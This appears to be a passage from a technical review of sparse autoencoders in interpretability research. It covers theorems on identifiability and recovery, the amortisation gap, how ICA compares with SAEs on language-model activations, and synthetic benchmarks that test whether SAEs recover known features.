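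Their proof uses the values of one source across all the data points instead of the values of all the sources at one point. If each source is independently active 1% of the time, a weighted sum of two sources is non-zero 1.99% of the time, and including more sources usually raises that percentage. So the sparsest signals one can make by combining the recordings are the sources themselves.

Searching for the sparsest combination directly is impractical, so Spielman and colleagues minimise the L1 norm instead. Let Y be the matrix with one data point per column. For some vector r, they choose the weights w that minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1. The constraint excludes w = 0 and keeps the problem a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Zibulevsky and Pearlmutter had proposed a similar search that only required w to have a length of at least one, which makes the problem much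 harder to solve.

Spielman and colleagues set r to one of the data points or the sum of two. The optimal solution under the constraint then usually picks out the source that is strongest in r. This requires the strongest source to stand out from the others. If all active values are 1 or −1, no source stands out in a single data point, but summing two data points that share exactly one active source can make that source stand out.

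Given on the order of d²·log²d data points, the algorithm recovers every source with high probability if at most about √d of them are active at once. It fails if more than about √(d·log d) are active. For 2,304 dimensions, ignoring constants, these limits are 48 and 134. So even with independent sources and no superposition or noise, this algorithm fails at numbers of active features that are common in SAEs.

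### Stable dictionaries and stable codes

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without reference to it. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This agreement is necessary for finding the true features but not sufficient. In the earlier example of two fair coins, every run that optimized for sparsity would return the same wrong answer, the sum and difference of the coins.

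Their first theorem shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. In the two-speaker example, suppose the dictionary contains both the speakers' columns, scaled to length one, and the two microphone axes. The recording (3.5, 4) is then 3.5 times the first axis plus 4 times the second, or about 2.24 times the first speaker's column plus 3.35 times the second's. Both codes have two non-zero entries and reconstruct the recording exactly. An L1 penalty would favour the speakers' code, because its entries sum to 5.59 rather than 7.5. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no such penalty, so two of them could share this dictionary and give different codes for the same recording.

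The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. Nelson and colleagues construct one whose columns all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, so an SAE with this dictionary could reconstruct activations well only if the activations were also close to that subspace. The dictionary of an SAE that fits a language model's varied activations can't have this extreme form, although parts of it might be similar.

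Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable. Its main requirement is a restricted isometry property that has to hold only for observed combinations of latents. For any two inputs in the data, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them.

The theorem also requires variety in the data. For every latent, some pair of inputs must share that latent and no other. For any two latents, some pair of inputs must have no active latents in common, with the first latent active on one input and the second on the other. If any latent is active on every input, no pair of inputs can meet this second condition. The values of the active latents must also vary enough to fill out the subspace of each active set. The proof, much like Hillar and Sommer's, matches the subspaces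 of the two SAEs and finds each direction where two subspaces meet.

After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues repaired the proof by correcting the requirement about values. While formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original requirement was too weak. It required codes to vary among inputs with the same active set in one SAE, but the proof needs them to vary among inputs that also share an active set in the other SAE.

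Reconstruction error is the largest obstacle to applying the theorem, which requires the error to stay below a limit on every input. For k = 40, the error must be less than 0.7% of the length of the longest activation, however good the dictionary is. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations of Pythia-160M to length one, and their SAEs had mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18. A typical error was therefore about 40% of the activation's length, so the theorem doesn't apply to these SAEs.

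The restricted isometry condition is closer to being met. Nelson and colleagues measure departures from it by averaging the squared differences between 1 and the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, where D_S contains the columns in a combined set S. To save computation, they approximate such a set with the 2k latents that have the largest values before the TopK rule. Adding this measure to the training loss lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia-160M. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.10. The theorem requires every observed set to satisfy the condition, and a low average doesn't rule out a few sets with nearly dependent columns.

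### When a trained network allows sparse recovery

All these results assume that activations are sparse sums. Zhou and Klindt's theorem derives the sums, but not their sparsity, from the way a classifier is trained. In their model, s lists the hidden variables behind an input, and the probability of each label is a softmax of the scores W\*s. The matrix W\* equals U\*A\*, where A\* compresses the variables into n′ numbers and U\* turns those numbers into scores. The network computes an activation h(s) and applies a linear readout U to get its own scores.

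If training reaches the best possible loss and the layer has at least n′ dimensions, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The differences between scores are then also equal, so Uh(s) matches W\*s up to a constant added to every score. Since W\*s is linear in s, the part of the activation that affects the readout must also be linear, so it equals As for some matrix A with UA = W\*. A therefore maps two combinations of variables to the same point exactly when A\* does. If the spark of A\* exceeds 2k, so does the spark of A, and the activation determines every k-sparse s.

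If the layer has fewer than n′ dimensions, the scores Uh(s) cannot take all the values that W\*s does. The best h(s) is then generally a nonlinear function of s, so a sparse linear dictionary would be the wrong model for the layer, even if the hidden variables were sparse.

Zhou and Klindt tested the case with enough dimensions at three levels of sparsity. As the loss approached zero, the learned matrix A suddenly aligned with A\*. A supervised sparse method recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly, while ordinary least squares explained only a share of the variance about equal to n′ divided by the number of variables. Unsupervised dictionary learning recovered only part of the information that the activations contained. Its average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time and fell when more were active.

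The theorem applies only to the layer that feeds the linear readout, whereas researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers, whose outputs pass through further nonlinear steps. Even at the last layer, the activation may contain a component that does not affect the readout's output. Under the theorem, this component can be any function of the variables, but an SAE trained on the whole activation has to reconstruct it too.

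Zhou and Klindt also describe a case in which no sparse decomposition is necessary. Each neuron represents one variable at the optimum if there are exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. The proof assumes that the label comes first and that the variables follow independent exponential distributions given the label. It also assumes that the average uncertainty about the variables is the same for every label.

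If networks recover the same underlying variables, neurons that respond to a single concept should have counterparts in other networks. Zhou and Klindt found that neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer matches in other models. This held in all twelve comparisons among four vision models and, more weakly, among three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the corresponding correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant. The results for the artificial networks fit the theory but don't test it closely, since similar training data could also produce similar neurons in networks that hadn't recovered any true variables.

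### The amortisation gap

An SAE can return the wrong code even when the dictionary is right and the codes are unique, because it applies one learned encoder to every activation instead of searching for each code separately. This is called amortisation. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call the difference between the best code the encoder can give and the best sparse code the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

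O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual encoder, a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, can't meet this standard in superposition if any two or more sources may be active together. This is because the values before the nonlinearity depend linearly on an activation with fewer dimensions than the code.

The three colours show how this causes errors. The latent for red should equal 1 for pure red at (1, 0), for yellow (red plus green) at (0.5, 0.87) and for magenta (red plus blue) at (0.5, −0.87). It should be 0 for black at (0, 0). Before the ReLU, its value is a linear function of the position plus a constant. If this value is 1 at both yellow and magenta, it is also 1 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0). If it is 1 at pure red too, it is 1 everywhere on the line through pure red and this midpoint. That line passes through black, so the latent would wrongly equal 1 there.

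A simple compromise is to take the inner product with each colour's direction and apply a ReLU. Yellow then gets the code (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0), so the right colours are active but at half strength. When the right latents are active, we can keep them and recalculate their values by least squares. But with more features, interference can also activate the wrong latents.

The number of active features limits how well a one-step method can work. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k² to read every k-sparse code to a fixed accuracy. Sparse optimisation needs a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. For features that are either 0 or 1, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a one-step ReLU readout finds the right active set for up to about √d active features in the worst case, and up to about d/log m when the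 active features are random.

Vompa's bound for random directions implies that, with 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, a linear readout has errors below 0.5 on every feature with 99% probability when up to 17 are active. This assumes that feature values lie between −1 and 1 and that there is no noise. The bound is conservative, so the true limit is higher, but it is still far below the 330 active features that L1 minimisation can handle.

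O'Neill and colleagues show only that the gap can't be zero across all k-sparse codes. This is consistent with earlier theorems guaranteeing that ReLU autoencoders recover sparse codes, because those theorems hold only for particular distributions or near the right solution. The gap could be small for a given language model if the combinations that cause errors are rare.

Replacing the encoder is one way to estimate how much it matters. Nelson and colleagues used an encoder with five steps, each correcting the code from the previous step. On synthetic data with random directions, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001, so nearly all of the error had come from the simple encoder. On real activations from Pythia-160M, most of the error remained, falling only from 0.179 to 0.148, and the codes became less consistent between training runs.

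Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might find features that the network itself can't read. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can carry out this kind of step-by-step correction. A language model could then use features that overlap too much for a standard SAE to separate. The proof doesn't establish whether trained models actually do this.

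## What independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders find in the same activations

SAEs closely resemble ICA because of their one-step encoder, which also causes the amortisation gap. Both methods project the activation onto a set of directions and favour directions along which most projections are small. With a few simplifications, their objectives are the same on whitened data.

### From a reconstruction cost to ICA

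On whitened data, ICA chooses a matrix W, with one direction w₁, w₂, … per row, to minimise the average of

g(w₁·x) + g(w₂·x) + …, subject to WWᵀ = I.

The function g is a smooth version of the absolute value, such as log cosh. The constraint makes the rows perpendicular and gives them length one. Without it, every row could shrink to zero or settle on the same source. Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the constraint with a reconstruction cost and minimised the average of

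λ‖WᵀWx − x‖² + g(w₁·x) + g(w₂·x) + …

This is the loss of an autoencoder with tied weights, meaning the decoder Wᵀ is the transpose of the encoder W. The autoencoder has no ReLU and no constants, and λ multiplies the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty.

The proof linking the two objectives starts from the reconstruction error, (WᵀW − I)x. Since whitened data have the identity matrix as their covariance, the average squared length of this error is ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Multiplying out the squares shows that this differs from ‖WWᵀ − I‖² only by a constant, so the average squared error measures how far W is from meeting ICA's constraint, WWᵀ = I. If W has no more rows than the data have dimensions, raising λ without limit forces W to meet the constraint exactly, and the autoencoder becomes ICA. With a finite λ, it approximates ICA.

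A large λ no longer enforces the constraint when the dictionary is overcomplete. The algebra still holds, but WWᵀ can't equal the identity, because at most d directions can be perpendicular in d dimensions. A very large λ then enforces only WᵀW = I, which means perfect reconstruction, and many poor dictionaries achieve that. Le and colleagues note that some rows can shrink to zero, since the others may be enough to reconstruct everything.

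Fixing the length of every row prevents this, but Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2016) prove in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* that rows can still duplicate one another. Their simplest example has four directions in a plane, arranged as two perpendicular pairs. The penalty ‖WWᵀ − I‖² is the same at every angle between the pairs, even when the pairs coincide. In a test with 32 dimensions, they started from two slightly noisy copies of the same perpendicular directions, and minimising the penalty left the copies nearly identical. A penalty that raised the overlaps to the fourth power pushed the copies apart.

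An overcomplete dictionary also needs a nonlinear encoder. The directions of the three colours from before are 120 degrees apart, so a linear encoder gives pure red the code (1, −0.5, −0.5), which has no zeros. A ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), but the proof doesn't cover encoders with a ReLU. The proof explains why ICA and the SAEs used on language models resemble each other, but it doesn't imply that they will find the same directions.

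### An early comparison on unequal terms

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, with several baselines, including ICA. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote a description of the text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict activations on other text. The direction's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

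The SAE latents scored far higher than the baselines in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and little better than the baselines in the final layer. ICA scored higher than the other baselines, which were single dimensions of the activation, random directions and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variance.

ICA converged so slowly that Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million activations, but they trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han (2026) add in *ICA Lens* that the baseline used an unoptimised FastICA program running on a CPU. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well ICA can do on a language model.

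### Getting ICA to converge

Liu and Han wrote a faster version for graphics processors and applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they sampled one million activations on the Pile-10k, a small collection of web text and other documents.

Standard FastICA accepts a result only when every component has stopped changing. On language model activations, a few components often keep oscillating, so the whole layer fails. Liu and Han divided each activation by its length, which they call row normalisation, before centring and whitening. They also accepted a layer if at least 95% of its components had stopped changing. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

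The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with one million activations.

| Rule for accepting a layer | Original activations | Normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Every component has settled | 2 | 8 |
| If that fails, 95% have settled | 6 | 10 |

The rise from 2 to 10 usable layers is thus partly due to a looser standard. Normalisation alone raises the number from 2 to 8. A later release, *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, contains all 768 components for each of the 12 layers, fitted to 5.47 million tokens. The fitting ran for exactly 20 iterations on every layer, which suggests that it stopped at a preset limit rather than when it converged.

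### The kurtosis of ICA, SAE and random directions

Liu and Han then projected the normalised activations onto their ICA components, the decoder columns of public SAEs, and 32,768 random directions per layer. The random projections were close to Gaussian. In all three models, the SAE directions had higher excess kurtosis than the random ones, and the ICA components had the highest.

ICA's lead is expected because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't measure kurtosis. But the training rewards sparse codes, so one would expect SAE directions to have somewhat heavier tails than random ones.

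To see what the ICA components respond to, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each of the three models and labelled them by hand. They gave 127 of the 150 a high-confidence label and found no clear label for eight. A second annotator tested the 127 labels on new sentences and found 121 fully supported and the other six partly supported. The audit covered only ICA components, so it can't show whether SAE latents or random directions would have received as many confident labels.

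They also measured how much text each component needs. Starting from a token that strongly activates the component, they removed all the preceding text and restored it one token at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest. Some examples:

| Label | Model and layer | Excess kurtosis | Average tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After" | GPT-2 Small, 0 | 298 | 1 |
| "Data" | Gemma 2 2B, 2 | 234 | 1 |
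| Study protocol | Qwen 3.5 2B, 18 | 46 | 3.5 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small, 10 | 31 | 3.2 |
| Immigration policy discussion | Gemma 2 2B, 24 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Cryptography, computer security | Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

In the full audit, the median excess kurtosis is about 45 for the 54 components that respond to particular words and 13 for the 15 that respond to a broad topic or genre. Across all components, higher kurtosis tended to go with less text needed (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). All eight audited components with an excess kurtosis of 1 or less have unclear or low-confidence labels.

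Cunningham and colleagues had also found that SAE latents with higher kurtosis were slightly easier to interpret. They give the correlation as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in a table. Liu and Han suggest that high kurtosis goes with local patterns, which an annotator can easily spot in a few examples. If so, ranking components by kurtosis favours those that detect words over those that detect topics.

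### Other explanations for heavy tails

These results bear on the second premise, that features are sparse. A direction that responds to something specific should have heavy tails, but heavy tails can have other causes.

A varying overall scale can raise the excess kurtosis in every direction. In the earlier example of a Gaussian vector with a shared random scale, every direction had an excess kurtosis of 13.5, although no direction was special. Normalisation largely removes this effect by giving every activation length one. Centring the data afterwards lets the lengths vary again, and the excess kurtosis along random directions shows whether this matters.

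*A Concentration Theorem for Projections* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma, 2012) proves that almost all random projections of high-dimensional data look like a mixture of Gaussians whose standard deviations are proportional to the lengths of the data vectors. The excess kurtosis of this mixture is three times the variance of the squared length, divided by the square of the mean squared length. Varying lengths would therefore give random directions heavy tails too. Since the random directions were close to Gaussian, variation in overall scale can't explain the much heavier tails of the ICA and SAE directions. The theorem is weak for data with a few dominant directions, which language model activations often have. But even then, a random scale that multiplies the whole vector independently of its direction raises the kurtosis of every projection.

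The comparison does not rule out a scale that only some dimensions share. Suppose that 10 of 768 whitened dimensions are active together on 1% of tokens, with independent Gaussian values, and that the rest are always Gaussian. As in the earlier example of two such sources, every direction within the group has an excess kurtosis of 297, and no rotation of the group fits better than another. But a typical random direction in the full space has only about 1.3% of its squared length in the group, so its excess kurtosis is about 0.05. Heavy tails can therefore reveal a selective group of dimensions without identifying individual features within it.

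Activations can look nearly Gaussian along random directions even when they are not mostly noise. According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008), if data vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another, most projections look Gaussian whatever structure the data have.

Outlier tokens could also cause high excess kurtosis. Some tokens, often the first in a document, have extremely long activations. Normalisation shortens them, but they may still all point the same way. If one token in 1,024 had a fixed value along some direction and all the others had zero, the excess kurtosis would be about 1,000. Such tokens could explain a few extreme components but not a high median across hundreds of directions. Only two of the 150 audited components responded mainly to a token's position, and their excess kurtoses were 11 and 12.

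A single data point can also give a direction high kurtosis. With a million points of Gaussian noise in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a direction that points at one of them has an excess kurtosis of about 5, close to the values for some of Gemma's topic components. The log cosh function gives one point very little weight, so FastICA is unlikely to find such a direction, but tests on new text are better evidence, and the annotators' sentences provide some. The "gaming language" component scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon and 0.16 on one with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

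The uneven frequency of words is harder to rule out. The "after" component scored about −22 on "after" in both test sentences that contained the word. If its scores have variance one, as whitening implies, the word would need to make up only about one token in 850 to produce the component's excess kurtosis of 298. Any layer that distinguishes words can have directions like this, because most words are rare.

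Liu and Han fitted ICA to the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary, counting every token once. These fits partly test whether heavy tails depend on word frequency. Five of the audited components came from them, and the four with labels, such as "kick" and "smiley emoji", had excess kurtoses between 13 and 107, so heavy tails can occur even when every token is equally frequent. But few entries in a vocabulary relate to kicking, so the rarity of a meaning still matters.

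Rare words are consistent with the premise, since a feature for "after" would be sparse. But they mean that much of the kurtosis may come from the text rather than from the model's computation. The topic components are better evidence of computation because they depend on context, but their tails are lighter. Even for the topic components, kurtosis supports only one of the meanings of sparsity.

### Probing, intervention and overlap

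Liu and Han also compared ICA with public SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Its sparse probing test selects the k features that best separate one class of text from the rest, such as world news from other news, and trains a simple classifier on only those features. Because ICA scores can be negative, they counted the positive and negative sides of each component as separate features.

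On average over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also beat SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries.

A small gap may be due to noise in the benchmark. Chanin (2026) measured this noise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by testing the same Gemma SAE with five random seeds. In sparse probing, a difference in accuracy between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035 when k is 1, or 0.012 when k is 5.

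The intervention test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, zeroes the N features most relevant to a class. A method does well if this damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. ICA outperformed the SAEs for small and medium N. The SAEs became more competitive at larger N, where the test zeroed much of ICA's smaller set of components.

This advantage is weak evidence because the test is unreliable. With N = 50, Chanin found an average score of 0.094, but the scores of two runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With N = 500, scores fell as SAEs received more training. Chanin recommends against using the test to evaluate SAEs. Liu and Han acknowledge the problem and treat the test as one check among several.

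To compare the directions themselves, Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE decoder column with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. Most of these similarities were moderate. This table gives the values for the audited components.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

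For comparison, the closest of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of 0.08 to 0.09. The lowest Gemma match is therefore no better than chance, while the median is far above chance. But a cosine of 0.43 means an angle of about 65 degrees. A component that blended five perpendicular SAE directions equally would have a cosine of 0.45 with each of them, so many ICA components could be mixtures of several latents. The largest cosine alone isn't enough to confirm this or to determine which method is closer to the model's features.

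Liu and Han took the lowest, median and highest match from each model and checked whether the SAE latent fired on the ICA component's strongest example. The latents in the three lowest matches didn't fire, and the other six did. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE latents mostly peaked on single tokens or short spans.

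### What each method has to assume

ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small. If a layer holds thousands more features in superposition, ICA must omit or blend most of them. It could find 768 heavy-tailed components whether the layer has 768 features or many more, so these results don't test superposition. The ICA Lens project suggests, under *Future projects*, fitting ICA to different collections of text and comparing the components. This could reveal more directions in total, although each fit would still have the same limit.

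An SAE can have far more latents than dimensions, but the person training it has to choose how sparse its code should be. With an L1 penalty, they choose the weight λ. With the TopK rule, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they choose k. A low average L0 in a TopK SAE therefore reflects the choice of k and isn't a finding about the model.

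When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction error changed smoothly with the number of active latents, and no sharp bend marked a natural level of sparsity. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but wrote that confirming it would require many more experiments.

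## Tests of feature recovery against known answers and random baselines

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they also test SAEs on invented features. They add these features together to make artificial activations, train an SAE on those activations, and count how many of the invented features it finds.

Small tests with invented feature directions have been encouraging. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier test, and the SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly if it had enough latents and the weight of its L1 penalty was in the right range. But such tests typically use about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension.

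### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger ratio, using 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature activated independently of the others, with a positive strength. In one version, every feature was active 0.625% of the time. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs. Both versions had about 20 active features per data point. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active.

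They compared TopK SAEs with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between data points. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the data on its own.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9%.

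These features are sparse, independent and non-Gaussian, and no two directions coincide, so unlimited data would identify them. The first three premises of the argument for SAEs therefore hold by construction, and the fourth, that training finds the right decomposition, is the one that fails. TopK succeeded when the frequencies were equal, so an SAE can find these directions. The experiment doesn't show whether the other designs got stuck during training or whether a wrong dictionary scores better on their objectives, as a blurred image did on the objectives for blurred photographs.

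A wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data fairly well because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space densely. Even for a random vector, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. An SAE that combines 20 such directions can account for much more of it.

The test is harder than its ratio of features to dimensions suggests. In 100 dimensions, average-case theory predicts that L1 minimisation can recover up to about 14 active features, or about 16 if the method uses the fact that they are non-negative. The data have 20 active features, equal to 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 3% to 14% for the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B described earlier. The low recovery rates may therefore understate how well the same designs work on a language model.

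### Why rare features disappear

Training minimises the average reconstruction error, so a feature affects the training loss roughly in proportion to how often it is active. The most frequent features in the long-tailed data occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. If an SAE ignores a feature that is active three times in a million, its average error hardly changes. It can usually reduce the error more by using a latent to refine its reconstruction of common feature combinations than by using it to represent such a rare feature.

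The most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. Korznikov and colleagues found that almost all the recovered features were frequent ones. A TopK SAE could therefore miss more than half of the features while missing very little of the activity.

An SAE used to look for something unusual in a model could miss a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour. Leaving that feature without a latent might add so little to the reconstruction error that training is unlikely to produce one.

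### A larger benchmark with related features

Features in a language model are unlikely to be independent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial data set in which some features depend on others. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They arranged 10,880 features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Each parent can have at most one active child at a time. Weaker correlations link features across the whole set, and feature frequencies follow a power law.

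Their SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the model has features. No such SAE can recover everything, so they use two measures that focus on the latents it has:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosines. A random dictionary would score roughly 0.15, and a perfect one scores 1.
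- The F1 score measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Precision is the share of its activations on which the matching feature is really active, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.86 give 0.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at seven levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using the true labels. These classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974.

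Each classifier is a linear map followed by a threshold, much like the encoder for a single latent. An encoder of this form can therefore detect the frequent features well, despite the amortisation gap. The SAEs fall short mainly because they have to find the features without labels and have too few latents for all of them.

A stronger encoder made recovery worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. They had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less variance, as expected, but Matching Pursuit explained more while its MCC and F1 fell. It apparently used accidental overlaps between feature directions to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

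The ranking of designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark and measured the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents. TopK again did best, with 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.83 at k = 100. Matryoshka did worst, with 0.31 and 0.38. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term to Matryoshka SAEs that revives latents that stop firing. Any of these differences could explain why one group's best design was the other's worst.

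Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are linear directions. Their artificial data show that SAEs would have trouble even if that assumption were true, but can't show whether a language model's features are linear, because the data are linear by construction. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features such a benchmark should include or how strongly those features should be correlated, and that real networks may contain structure that nobody has thought to include.

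### Which standard tests track true recovery

Researchers usually judge SAEs on real models by indirect tests such as those in SAEBench. They can check these tests on artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests, and compared each SAE's scores with how well it had recovered the true features.

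In the artificial version of sparse probing, a classifier uses a few latents to predict whether a given feature is active. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) works as before, but with artificial features instead of classes of text. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two properties always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then zeroes the latents linked to the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears.

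As a control, Chanin also ran sparse probing and TPP on features the SAEs had no room to learn, those outside the 4,096 most frequent. Scores on these features shouldn't rise with true recovery. The table gives the rank correlations with MCC.

| Test | Latents used or zeroed | Features the SAE has room for | Control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
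| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | – |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing is the only one of the three that behaves roughly as it should, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing accuracy also tracks MCC more closely than it tracks F1, because the classifier can set its own threshold and so compensate for a latent that fires too often.

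TPP tracked the control features better than the features the SAEs could have learned. SCR looks acceptable when it zeroes ten latents, but even then 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin constructed from the true directions and activations. When SCR zeroed 500 latents, SAEs with better recovery tended to score worse.

Chanin could not check two other common tests in this way. Automated interpretability needs text that a language model can describe, and the editing test RAVEL needs a model that can answer questions. Artificial features provide neither, so nobody knows how closely scores on these tests follow recovery of the true features.

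### SAEs with frozen random parts

Another way to check a test is to give it something that should fail. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while preventing parts of them from learning:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder may adjust each direction, but the cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
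- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can change only the thresholds at which latents fire and the decoder.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on four tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from its strongest examples, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. Sparse probing used a single latent to classify texts. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers, such as which language people speak there. The fourth test measured explained variance.

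In the headline results, the baselines score close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
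|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure. The frozen decoder does well at probing but badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The baselines therefore do not fully match trained SAEs, but the gaps are small for SAEs whose directions or firing patterns are random.

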